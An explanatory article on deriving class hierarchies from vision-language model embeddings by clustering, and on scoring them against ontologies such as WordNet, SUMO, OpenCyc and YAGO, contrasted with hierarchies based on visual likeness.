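# Scoring class hierarchies learned from image embeddings against WordNet, SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO

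## Class hierarchies, image embeddings and ontologies

A class hierarchy orders classes from specific to general. For example, every cat is a mammal, and every mammal is an animal. People write such hierarchies by hand in biology, library catalogues and ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the classes in a domain and how they relate. An image-recognition model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures of similar things tend to get similar lists. The model contains no explicit hierarchy, but a short computation can use these similarities to derive a tree of classes to compare with one that people wrote. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 13 models and three published ontologies, and is the fullest such study so far.

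### Embeddings, cosine distance and class averages

A picture's embedding is the list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a model computes for it. Geometrically, the list is an arrow from the origin of a space with that many dimensions. The model treats two pictures as alike when their arrows point in nearly the same direction.

Cosine distance measures how far two directions differ. For embeddings u and v it is

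d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way, 1 for arrows at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. In two dimensions, take u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). The product is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Doubling v to (8, 6) changes nothing, since only direction counts.

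To build a hierarchy of classes from embeddings of single pictures, the usual step is to average the embeddings within each class. CIFAR-10, a small standard collection, has ten classes with 5,000 training pictures each, and averaging the embeddings of the 5,000 cat pictures, entry by entry, gives one vector for *cat*. Averaging assumes that a single point can represent a class, an assumption Schwalbe and colleagues state openly. If the pictures of a class form two separate clusters, the average falls between them, where there may be no pictures.

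### Zero-shot classification

The models are vision-language models, which have one encoder for images and another for text. The best known is CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. In each training step, the encoders process a batch of N images and their N texts, and training raises the cosine similarity (1 minus the distance) of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. With batches of 32,768, each step has more than a billion false pairs. After training, a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" should have embeddings that point in roughly the same direction.

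This makes it possible to classify pictures without further training ("zero-shot"). One embeds a short text for each class, usually "A photo of a {label}.", then embeds the picture and picks the class whose embedding is nearest. The best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. This matched ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. *Generative Models* (2026) still describes the same prompt template and the same fixed set of class embeddings.

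The wording of the text affects classification accuracy. ImageNet has one class for crane birds and another for construction cranes, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet by using the template instead of the bare label, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 templates for each class. A class embedding that comes from text is therefore often an average too. Schwalbe and colleagues tried class embeddings from images, from text, and from the mean of the two.

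Zero-shot accuracy depends on which class embedding is nearest to each image, and hardly at all on how the class embeddings are arranged relative to one another. Two models could classify every image correctly even if *cat* is near *dog* in one and near *truck* in the other. Schwalbe and colleagues likewise warn that similarities may separate the classes accurately and still violate human expectations. Accuracy therefore cannot show how a model arranges its classes, so one has to examine the arrangement directly.

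### Is-a relations, trees and directed acyclic graphs

The links in a class hierarchy are is-a relations. Class P is above class C if everything that belongs to C also belongs to P. For example, animal is above cat because every cat is an animal. Is-a relations are transitive, so if every cat is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, then every cat is an animal. Ontologies also contain many other kinds of relation, such as the part-of relation between a wheel and a car, but the comparison with image models uses only is-a relations.

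In a tree, every class except the topmost has exactly one parent, so only one path leads from any class to the top. Hierarchies written by people are often not trees. In WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into entries and links the entries by meaning, *dog* has two parents, *canine* and *domestic animal*. The path through *canine* reaches *animal* in seven steps, passing through *carnivore*, *placental*, *mammal*, *vertebrate* and *chordate*, while the path through *domestic animal* takes two. From *animal*, a single path continues through *organism* and *living thing* up to *entity*. Readers can inspect WordNet with the Python toolkit NLTK.

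A structure like this is a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that each link has an upper and a lower end, and "acyclic" means that following links upward never leads back to the starting point. A class may have several parents, and several routes may connect two classes, so any measure that counts steps must also specify which route to count. Large ontologies are not always acyclic. Schwalbe and colleagues note that those derived from Wikipedia often contain loops, in which A is above B, B is above C, and C is above A. They search for these loops and delete the link that closes each one, until none remain.

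Much of the later comparison uses the lowest common ancestor, the most specific class that lies above all the classes in a given set. For dog and cat in WordNet it is *carnivore*, as NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* shows. *Mammal*, *animal* and *entity* also lie above both but are less specific. The lowest common ancestor is always unique in a tree, but not always in a directed acyclic graph. In NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet_lch*, for example, *sidereal day* and one sense of *body* have two, *attribute* and *measure*. The result can also depend on how the software measures depth. On the same page, the lowest common ancestor of *policeman* and *chef* is *person* if the depth of a class is its longest route from the top, but the more general *organism* if it is the shortest. These cases are rare, but they show that choosing a single lowest common ancestor is partly a matter of convention.

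### Clustering four classes by hand

The model's tree comes from agglomerative clustering, which starts with each class in its own group and repeatedly merges the two nearest groups until one is left. The following example uses invented cosine distances between the embeddings of four classes.

| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| dog | 0.10 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
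| car | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.08 |
| truck | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0 |

Car and truck have the smallest distance, 0.08, so they merge first. The algorithm then computes the distance from this new group to each remaining class. Under average linkage, this is the mean over all pairs, which gives (0.60 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.62 for cat and (0.56 + 0.58) / 2 = 0.57 for dog. Cat and dog are only 0.10 apart, so they merge second. The mean of the four distances between the two remaining groups is 0.595, and they join at that height to form the root.

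The result is a binary tree with four leaves and three inner nodes, each with two children. In general, n classes give n − 1 inner nodes, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999. The tree is always binary because the procedure joins two groups at a time. Even if three breeds of dog were equally distant from one another, it would join two of them first and add the third afterwards. In WordNet, *dog* has many direct children, including *basenji*, *corgi* and *dalmatian*. The method therefore produces some mismatch with a hand-written hierarchy, whichever model supplies the embeddings.

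Two other rules for the distance between groups are single linkage, which takes the smallest distance between their members, and complete linkage, which takes the largest. In the example both give the same tree, with the root at 0.56 for single linkage and 0.64 for complete linkage. When the distances lie closer together, the choice of rule can change which groups merge, so the tree depends on the clustering method as well as the model. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) compared several settings in a pilot study on CIFAR-10 and got the best results from complete linkage with Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between matching entries. In the 2026 study, the same researchers used average linkage with cosine distance because CLIP's training uses cosine similarity.

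The inner nodes have no names, because the computation records only which vectors lie closer together. Anyone looking at the finished tree would add the names themselves, writing *animal* over cat and dog and *vehicle* over car and truck. To compare the tree with an ontology, one has to match each inner node to a counterpart in the ontology and then score how well the links agree.

### What the classes have in common, and who decides

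The absence of names matters because models may group things for different reasons than people would. Keser and colleagues give an example using the CIFAR-10 classes frog, cat, dog and horse. A tree based on biology separates the frog, an amphibian, from the three mammals. A tree based on the backgrounds of the photographs might put the frog with the horse, since both appear mostly outside, while cats and dogs often appear indoors. They call this a Clever Hans effect, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. A model that relies on backgrounds may classify ordinary photographs well but fail on a dog in a meadow.

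Cat and dog are together in both trees, so the most reassuring pair cannot be used to tell whether a tree reflects biology or background. Only the position of the horse distinguishes the two. This is a reason to examine the whole tree, not just the groupings that look sensible.

The four-animal example is only an illustration, but similar cases have been measured. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* that a standard image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits. They attribute this to similar texture, colour or background, so the case does not isolate background as the cause. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, by two of the same researchers, Lampinen and Greff (2025), describes a test in which people and models pick the odd one out of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most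 people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat, which Lampinen and Greff attribute to superficial features such as background colour and texture. Researchers quoted in the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* report that people tend to sort objects mainly by what they are and what one knows about them, while models tend to rely more on visual properties such as shape and colour.

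Schwalbe and colleagues want to check a model's class hierarchy for biased groupings, such as sorting *man* and *woman* mainly by hair when both belong under *person*. Keser and colleagues are also concerned with unfamiliar objects. If an object is outside a system's list of classes, the system could still assign it to a broader class, which is useful because an unknown animal calls for different handling from an unknown static object. This works only if the model's broader classes are the ones its users expect.

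Judging whether the learned tree matches the one people would draw requires a standard for comparison, and there are three proposals. Schwalbe and colleagues use a published ontology because it explicitly records how people classify things. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, argue that a hierarchy for an image model should follow visual likeness, which places a bird closer to a plane than to a cat, whereas WordNet does the opposite. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare models directly with human judgments, using the choices that large numbers of participants make when they pick the odd one out of three pictures.

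## The case for checking a model against a published ontology

A published ontology states which classes belong under which, in a form that both people and programs can read, and its contents do not depend on the model under test. Keser and colleagues therefore consider it a natural basis for verifying a neural network. A programmer can check a sorting routine against a written description of what it must do. No one can write a comparable description of how to recognise a cat from pixels, so people train networks on examples instead. But people can say exactly that a cat is a mammal and a truck is a vehicle, and they have done so for decades in resources such as WordNet, SUMO (a general-purpose ontology) and Cyc (a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, with OpenCyc as its public version). These resources already specify one part of what the model learns, and the proposal is to test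 that part.

### Ontologies as specifications

Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, describe an ontology as a set of logical statements that limit what its terms can mean. In their example of a university ontology, every researcher is a person with a PhD and every professor is a researcher with a tenured position, so a program can infer that every professor is a person. They value ontologies as reference models because these are consistent and record an agreed view of a domain. Their main concern is designing explainable systems, but both properties also matter for testing, because a test needs a standard that does not contradict itself and that more than one person accepts.

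Researchers had already tested trained networks against written rules of other kinds. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) used the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. Their object detectors reported people but not arms or eyes, so the researchers trained small add-on models to detect these body parts from the detectors' intermediate values. An arm with no reported person nearby broke the rule and suggested that the detector had missed someone. This one rule exposed a substantial share of the detection errors. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) extend the approach to rules such as "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign", and propose searching for tiny changes to a picture that make a network break such rules.

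A detector that breaks one of these rules by finding an arm without a person has made a mistake on a particular picture, but a misplaced class in a hierarchy need not cause any mistake. Zero-shot accuracy hardly depends on how the classes are arranged. A mismatch with the ontology is a warning about how the model may behave on other pictures, and it is useful only if odd groupings tend to go with errors there. Keser and colleagues expect that they do, since an odd grouping may be a Clever Hans effect. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, mention an association between *apron* and *female* as the kind of bias that a check against an ontology should reveal.

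Lee and colleagues also show that the choice of ontology matters. Grouping *dog* and *cat* under *pet* makes it easy to predict that they will appear near people, while a zoological classification does not. Both groupings are correct but suit different tasks. Lee and colleagues expect that verifying vision models will require smaller, task-specific ontologies, which may take considerable effort to write. Until those exist, a general ontology is the closest available substitute, and a mismatch with it may only show that the model's task required a different ontology.

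Other researchers use taxonomies to grade what a model writes. *Taxonomy Aware Evaluation of Vision Language Models* (Snaebjarnarson, 2025) considers models that describe a picture in free text. If the correct label is *pine tree* and the model answers "pines in the snow", an exact comparison fails, so the evaluator must first match the answer to a class in the taxonomy. Using a taxonomy to grade an answer about a particular picture is easier to defend than using it to grade how a model arranges the classes.

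### The 2024 pilot on CIFAR-10

Keser and colleagues first tried the idea on three versions of CLIP: the convolutional network ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. They embedded the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as text, clustered the vectors and placed each group at the average of its members. They took names for the groups from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. For each class in a group, they collected the ConceptNet entries linked to it by one of five relations, including "is a", "part of" and "made of". They then named the group after the entry whose text embedding was nearest to it. They deliberately allowed a wide range of names so that one such as *indoor* could reveal that a model had grouped two animals by where people photograph them.

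The trees differed considerably between models. In one tree from ResNet-50, the first test was whether an object was a "vehicle" and the second was whether it was "meat". The transformers' trees looked more sensible to the researchers. To measure this, they classified the 10,000 test pictures by walking down each tree from the top, always moving to the nearer child. ViT-L/14 reached an accuracy of 0.92 this way, against 0.95 when it picked the nearest class directly.

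The wording of the class text affected the trees more than ordinary classification. Adding "a photo of a" before the class name raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the tree from 0.46 to 0.67, while its direct accuracy barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. The new wording had evidently rearranged the classes relative to one another without making them easier to recognise. A hierarchy built from text embeddings therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

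Keser and colleagues treated the tree's classification accuracy as a sign that it agreed with people, since people had supplied the labels. This is indirect evidence at best, because the labels cover only the ten classes at the bottom of the tree. A tree that groups frogs with horses can still classify a picture of a frog correctly. Keser and colleagues listed automatic comparison with an ontology such as Cyc as a future test, and the 2026 study of 13 models made such comparisons.

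The pilot included one direct test of a given hierarchy. The researchers took the tree that Wan and colleagues had provided for CIFAR-10 and named its inner nodes, once with WordNet and once with the language model GPT-4. They then put each class name after the names of all its parents, so that "cat" might become "animal, pet, cat", and assigned each picture to the nearest of the ten longer texts. They reasoned that accuracy should be higher when the parents better fit a model's image embeddings of a class.

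| Model | Class prompt alone | With WordNet parents | With GPT-4 parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

All three models did far worse with the added names. They did worst on classes whose parents had technical names, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", and got most pictures of those classes wrong. Keser and colleagues concluded that the models either had not learned these parts of the hierarchy or had learned something inconsistent with them.

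Either of these explanations could account for the test result. Few photo captions contain the phrase "non-mammalian vertebrate", so adding it to a prompt may push the text embedding in an arbitrary direction even if the model represents the animal hierarchy correctly. Cat and dog also share most of their parent classes, so adding the parents makes their prompts more alike and harder for the model to separate, however correct the hierarchy is.

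A control with equally long prompts and parent names that suit the model would help. Keser and colleagues report one using names from each model's own tree, and found almost no loss of accuracy. But the three accuracies they give for it, 0.67, 0.85 and 0.92, are identical to those for walking down the tree, so it is unclear whether they come from a separate run. The fall from 0.95 to 0.52 is good evidence that CLIP is sensitive to added words, but weak evidence about its class hierarchy.

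### How the 2026 study builds and names a tree

The 2026 study kept the pilot's outline but replaced most of the details. Its 13 models are nine versions of CLIP, two of SigLIP, and one each of ALIGN and FLAVA. Its classes come from four datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CUB, the last of which has pictures of 200 kinds of bird. Combining each model with each dataset and each of three ways of computing the class vectors gives 156 main experiments.

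The procedure starts with one vector for each class, taken from pictures, from text or from the mean of the two. For the text version, the researchers average the embeddings of several phrases made from the class's WordNet entry: "a photo of" followed by each synonym in turn, one phrase that lists all the synonyms, and one that contains the dictionary definition. They also had a language model, Llama 3, list visible features of each class, such as whiskers and pointed ears for a cat. These lists alone gave significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than the WordNet phrases, so the main experiments use only WordNet, except for those on birds, which use both.

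Using definitions also gives text embeddings some information about the taxonomy that image embeddings lack. WordNet's definition of *cat*, for example, begins with "feline mammal", which names two broader classes. This matters when comparing how well trees built from text and trees built from pictures agree with an ontology.

The next step is agglomerative clustering with cosine distance and average linkage, which can produce very deep trees. A balanced binary tree fits 1,000 classes into ten levels, but the ImageNet trees had an average maximum depth of 51. Many nodes along such a deep branch can do little more than separate one class or a small group from a large remainder. Few ontologies have a class such as "all these dogs except the corgi", so many inner nodes will have no natural counterpart.

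Each inner node then gets its own vector, the mean of its children's vectors, rescaled to length 1. For two children at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the mean is (0.7, 0.7). Its length is about 0.99, and rescaling gives roughly (0.71, 0.71). Rescaling keeps tight groups, whose means are longer, from counting for more than loose ones when the procedure averages them further up the tree. It does not change a node's cosine distance to any other vector.

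The last step is naming the inner nodes. The researchers embed WordNet nouns and adjectives as text and match them to the nodes one to one, so that no two nodes share a name. Picking the nearest word for each node would often repeat names. As an invented example, suppose a node over cat, dog and horse lies at distance 0.20 from *animal* and 0.22 from *mammal*, while the node above it, which also includes frog, lies at 0.21 from *animal* and 0.30 from *mammal*. Both are nearest to *animal*. If each word can be used only once, calling the lower node *mammal* and the upper one *animal* gives a total distance of 0.43, and the reverse gives 0.50. The first assignment has the smaller total and is also the correct one in this example.

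One-to-one matching makes the finished tree harder to interpret because each node's name depends on all the other nodes. A node may get a poor name if the matching gives a better one to another node. A strange name among the 999 inner nodes of the ImageNet tree therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has formed a strange group.

### Scoring the links and the groups

Before scoring, the researchers turn each ontology into a graph of classes and their parents. They use SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO, a knowledge base that draws on Wikipedia. They count both "subclass of" and "instance of" as parent links, although only the first is transitive. For example, Rex is an instance of *dog*, and *dog* is an instance of *species*, but Rex is not a species. Existing mappings connect the WordNet entries to nodes in the three ontologies.

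The main measure is the hierarchical consistency score. It starts by assigning, or grounding, every inner node u of the model's tree to the lowest common ancestor of the classes beneath it:

ρ(u) = LCA({M(l) : l is a leaf class under u}),

where M(l) is the ontology's node for the class l. In an ontology that follows WordNet here, the node above cat and dog becomes *carnivore*, whatever name the matching step gave it. A leaf class simply keeps its own node.

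Each edge of the tree then receives a score. Let δ be the number of steps on the shortest downward path in the ontology from ρ(u) to ρ(v), where v is a child of u. The score is

S(u → v) = min(1, 1 / (0.5 δ)),

or 0 if there is no downward path. Take an edge from *animal* to *canine*. If the ontology lists *canine* directly under *animal*, δ is 1 and the fraction is 1/0.5 = 2, which the cap reduces to 1. If only *mammal* lies between them, δ is 2 and the score is 1/1 = 1. If three classes lie between them, δ is 4 and the score is 1/2 = 0.5. The factor 0.5, which the researchers adapted from earlier work on path lengths in WordNet, thus allows the tree to skip one level without penalty.

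If both ends of an edge have the same grounding, δ is 0 and the formula divides by zero, although the cap suggests the score should be 1. An edge scores 0 if no path connects its two groundings, but this is very unlikely when both are common ancestors, which affects what a random tree would score.

The score of the whole tree is the average over its edges. A binary tree with n leaf classes has 2n − 2 edges, so a tree of cat, dog, car and truck has six. Suppose the two edges below the root have δ = 4 and the other four have δ = 1 or 2. The score is then (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6, or about 0.83. The tree groups the four classes as most people would but still loses points, because the ontology has levels between the root and the two groups that a tree of four classes cannot reproduce. Scores are therefore hard to compare between ontologies with different numbers of levels.

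The study's supplement defines a second measure, cluster consistency, which scores nodes instead of edges. It looks up the named node P in the ontology and counts the steps d between P and the lowest common ancestor of its children. The score is 1 if the two coincide, 0 if no path connects them, and otherwise

S₁(P) = 1 / (1 + k d), with k ≈ 0.225.

The researchers chose k so that the score falls to one half at four to five steps, which matches the average depth of about 4.5 that they measured for leaf classes in the three ontologies. The two formulas treat the same number of steps differently:

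| Steps | Edge score, 1/(0.5 δ) capped at 1 | Cluster consistency, 1/(1 + 0.225 d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The two scores also measure different things. Cluster consistency depends on whether each group gets the right name. If the matching step names the group of cat and dog *animal* but their lowest common ancestor in the ontology is *carnivore*, the score drops even though the grouping is sound. The hierarchical consistency score depends only on which classes the tree puts together, so it is the better measure of the arrangement, and the study's main results use it.

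Both scores are quick to compute. With SUMO, the validation took about one second for CIFAR-10 and 20 seconds for ImageNet. With YAGO, the largest graph, ImageNet took about five minutes. The study also uses an edit distance to the closest tree that the ontology contains, which takes more computation. Because the two scores run quickly, a developer could recompute them for every new version of a model without recruiting anyone to judge the results.

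### What the method assumes

Keser and colleagues set out their assumptions in 2024, and most carry over to the later study. The central one is that the distance between embeddings measures how much their meanings differ. Their main reason is that arithmetic on embeddings often matches meaning. In language models, the step from *queen* to *king* roughly equals the step from *woman* to *man*, and in one image network the vectors for *green* and *wood* add up to something close to *tree*. These examples show that directions in the space carry meaning, but not that the nearest class is the closest relative in a taxonomy. The *tree* example even suggests the opposite, since it builds a class from its colour and material.

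Studies of hierarchies within these models provide more direct evidence. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2024), in *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations*, found that models such as CLIP capture hierarchies among the texts that can describe an image, without being trained to do so. *Spectral Stratification of Semantic Abstraction in Vision-Language Models* reports that the directions in which embeddings vary most carry broad distinctions, while the remaining directions carry finer ones. Keeping only the leading directions preserved coarse retrieval but harmed fine-grained retrieval. This suggests that an extracted tree should be more reliable at its upper levels, where animals separate from vehicles, than at its lower levels. Cosine distance combines all directions into one number, so the small differences between dog breeds could be lost among larger ones.

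Even a perfect measure of similarity would not show which of two classes contains the other, because distance is symmetric. Every cat is an animal and not every animal is a cat, but the distance between *cat* and *animal* is the same in both directions. The clustering procedure sets the direction of the links in the tree by always placing a merged group above its members. Keser and colleagues note that they treat similarity as symmetric because they follow geometric models of it instead of psychological ones.

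Keser and colleagues also assume that subclasses lie evenly around their parent, so that the mean of the children is a good place for the parent. They concede that this does not hold in general and defend it as a simplification that has worked so far. They further assume that a point between two class vectors corresponds to a concept people would recognise, which they call very strong and by no means guaranteed. This is easier to accept for the midpoint of *cat* and *dog* than for that of *cat* and *truck*, yet a binary tree needs points of the second kind near its root.

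These assumptions affect some measures more than others. The names, cluster consistency and classification by walking down the tree use the parents' vectors, so they depend on where the parents lie. The hierarchical consistency score uses only the groupings. It still needs the class vectors and the distances between them to be meaningful, but it would be valid even if the means represented the broader classes poorly.

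Building a tree from text requires that a class's description and its pictures have similar embeddings. The pilot casts doubt on this, because in all three versions of CLIP the texts and the pictures occupied separate regions of the space. Classification can still work, but a tree built from text describes how the classes are arranged in the text region, and they may be arranged differently in the image region.

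The most serious objection, from Lee, Schwalbe and colleagues, is that a single point is too simple to represent a concept. In larger object detectors, the examples of one concept can spread widely, overlap with those of another or fall into separate subgroups. They suggest representing concepts as regions or distributions, which would also suit is-a relations better because one region can lie inside another. However, points take little computation for any vision-language model and work with standard clustering software.

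### Uses, and which side to correct

The most immediate use is to find groupings that rest on backgrounds or other irrelevant features. Keser and colleagues suggest testing a suspicious grouping with edited pictures, in which a program paints a new background around the same object. This would answer the earlier objection that a mismatch is not itself an error, because the mismatch would only identify a grouping to test, and the edited pictures would show whether the model fails. The 2026 study adds two uses. A developer could compare several models before choosing one, or search for the prompt wording that brings a model closest to the ontology of a specialised field.

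The researchers also want to correct models. Keser and colleagues proposed penalising unwanted hierarchies during training. The 2026 study instead leaves the model unchanged and trains a small network to move the model's embeddings towards a target tree. In a test on CIFAR-10 with four models and target trees taken from SUMO, this reduced the distance to the target by 11% to 29%. Zero-shot accuracy with image-based class vectors fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The researchers describe the loss as moderate, but it is large for a partial correction, and few developers would accept it unless the new arrangement prevented errors they cared about more.

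Finally, the study proposes using models to extend or correct ontologies. A model trained on millions of captioned pictures may group classes in useful ways that the editors of an ontology overlooked. This is hard to reconcile with treating the ontology as a specification, although programmers do revise specifications when a program exposes a mistake in them. They can do so because they know what the program is for and can judge whether the program or the specification is wrong. Keser and colleagues allow that people may learn an alternative solution from a mismatch, but consider a fault in the model more probable. Deciding between these explanations in a given case requires evidence from outside both the tree and the ontology, such as the model's errors on new pictures or the judgment of people who know the domain.

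## The case for letting the hierarchy follow visual likeness

An ontology classifies things by what they are, but an image model has only their appearance to work with. Wan and colleagues conclude that a hierarchy for such a model should group classes that look alike, even where this departs from the ontology. WordNet places birds closer to cats than to planes because birds and cats are both animals. But birds and planes often share a background of sky in photographs, so Wan and colleagues consider them more similar than birds and cats. On this view, a tree that puts *bird* next to *plane* does not show a fault in the model, because WordNet was built to organize word meanings rather than images.

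### Neural-backed decision trees

The argument comes with a working system, the neural-backed decision tree of Wan and colleagues. Image classifiers such as ResNet18 end in a layer with one weight vector for each class. The network turns a picture into a vector x and picks the class whose weight vector has the largest inner product with x. A neural-backed decision tree replaces this single choice with a series of choices down a tree, so that a person can follow the steps (animal, mammal, cat) and see where one went wrong.

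One method builds the tree from the classifier's weight vectors. It scales each vector to length 1, applies agglomerative clustering, and gives every inner node the average of the weight vectors of the leaf classes below it. The tree therefore depends on how the classifier separates its classes, not on what the average picture of a class contains.

To classify a picture, the system computes a probability for each child of each inner node from the inner products of x with the children's vectors. The probability of a leaf class k is the product of the probabilities along its path:

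p(k) = ∏ p(next node | node), from the root down to k.

Suppose that for a blurred picture of a cat, the root assigns 0.45 to *animal* and 0.55 to *vehicle*. Below *animal*, *cat* gets 0.9, and below *vehicle*, *car* and *truck* get 0.5 each. Always moving to the likelier child leads to a vehicle. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.405 for *cat* and 0.275 for each vehicle, so a system that compares these products picks *cat*. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, a larger network reached 67.72% accuracy with the products and 64.39% by always taking the likelier child. Schwalbe and colleagues later used the likelier-child method to test how faithful their trees were.

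A tree added to an ordinary trained classifier does badly when there are many classes, because training has separated the leaf classes from one another but not the groups. Wan and colleagues therefore retrain the network with a combined loss,

L = β L_class + ω L_tree,

where L_class penalises a low probability for the right class in the ordinary output and L_tree does the same for the tree's output. The weight ω grows during training while β shrinks. For ResNet18, the retraining raised the tree's accuracy from 61.93% to 77.09% on CIFAR-100 and from 45.51% to 64.23% on TinyImageNet. These figures describe networks trained to fit a tree, whereas Schwalbe and colleagues compare models with ontologies as they find them.

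### Names for visual groups

Wan and colleagues name each inner node after the lowest common WordNet ancestor of the leaf classes below it. They concede that this often fails, because WordNet's nouns cover few of the properties that make pictures alike. A pencil and a wire are both cylindrical, and fish and boats both appear in water, but *cylindrical* and *aquatic* are not classes of object. The lowest common ancestor of *fish* and *boat* is so general that it also covers chairs and trees, and it does not explain why the hierarchy groups the two.

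The same weakness affects the hierarchical consistency score, which also grounds nodes in common ancestors. A node that groups *fish* and *boat* is grounded in a very general concept, and the long paths from that concept down to the two classes receive low scores, however good the visual reason for the group. A low score can therefore mean that the ontology has no name for the group.

Wan and colleagues have a better way to test what a node means. They guess a meaning, collect images of classes the network has never seen, and count how many go to the expected child. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, they guessed that the root separated *animal* from *vehicle*, and between 80% and 95% of the unseen animals and vehicles went to the expected side. The same test would work for a guess such as "in water", even if no ontology contains that concept.

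### Induced hierarchies against WordNet

The main evidence for letting the hierarchy follow visual likeness is a 2020 comparison of hierarchies on ResNet18. The last column is for a tree that splits the training images where doing so best separates them by class.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Induced hierarchy | WordNet | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.82% | 94.37% | 93.97% |
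| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 74.08% | 64.45% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 64.23% | 60.26% | 52.09% |

The induced hierarchy beats WordNet on all three datasets, by 0.45, 3.01 and 3.97 percentage points. Wan and colleagues attribute this to WordNet's focus on concepts instead of looks. But the induced hierarchy also has the advantage of coming from a trained classifier's own weights. A tree based on people's judgments of what looks alike would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. The last column also shows that a tree derived from pictures can do much worse than WordNet, which Wan and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

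Their own trees do not always support the example of the bird and the plane. A network with 97.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 produced a tree that separated animals from vehicles, as WordNet does, while a weaker one, at 93.64%, grouped airplane, cat and frog. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that better networks arrange their classes in a visually sounder way, but that arrangement is also the taxonomic one. Across the 13 models of the 2026 study, however, higher accuracy went with slightly lower agreement. In the tree that Schwalbe and colleagues extracted from SigLIP's image embeddings, *bird* is oddly paired with *deer*, another animal, under the name "avifaunal".

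Wan and colleagues also asked whether people can use the trees. In one survey, people had to find the one misclassified picture among three. They found it in 237 of 600 responses when they saw the tree's decisions, and in 87 when they saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most. Guessing would find it in about 200. In another survey, with heavily blurred pictures, 312 of 600 responses agreed with the tree's answer, although it was right for only 30% of the pictures. The surveys did not include a WordNet tree, so they cannot show that people find a visual hierarchy easier to follow. The steps people saw even had taxonomic names such as "Animal" and "Mammal".

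Researchers still use the method. In *HCL-FF*, Yao, Chen and Kuo (2026) train the early layers of a network on broad groups of classes and the later layers on finer ones. They mention taxonomies and word embeddings as possible sources for the groups, but take theirs from clustered class weights, as Wan and colleagues do. On CIFAR-100, their system was 17 percentage points more accurate than an earlier one of the same type. But it also has a second new training objective, so we can't tell from the total gain how much the groups contributed.

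### How far looks and WordNet agree

If looks and meaning went together closely, it would hardly matter which of them a hierarchy followed. Researchers have measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same n items:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The value is 1 for identical orderings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. As an invented example, suppose WordNet ranks four classes by closeness to *bird* as cat, dog, plane, truck, and the pictures rank them as plane, cat, dog, truck. The differences are 1 for cat, 1 for dog, 2 for plane and 0 for truck. Their squares add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Moving *plane* from third place to first is enough to bring the correlation down from 1 to 0.4.

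For *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics*, Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues (2016) ran 20,000 ImageNet pictures through the classifier GoogLeNet, recorded over a million internal values for each picture, and averaged them for each of the 1,000 classes. For every class, they ranked the other 999 by cosine similarity and compared the result with nine rankings based on WordNet. The mean correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.49, depending on the WordNet measure. GoogLeNet had learned from 1,000 separate labels with no hierarchy, so the agreement must have come from the pictures. The figures are somewhat favourable, because the researchers chose how to average and normalise the values by the correlations this produced.

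The agreement was also higher for the middle layers (0.46) than for the top (0.41) or bottom (0.36) ones, though Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues do not treat these values as definitive. Trees built only from the end of a network, like those of Wan and colleagues, may therefore understate how much taxonomic order the network contains. On a two-dimensional map of the classes, living things separated from everything else almost without error. Context may explain some of the exceptions, since the snorkel and the dog sled appeared among the living things that usually surround them in photographs.

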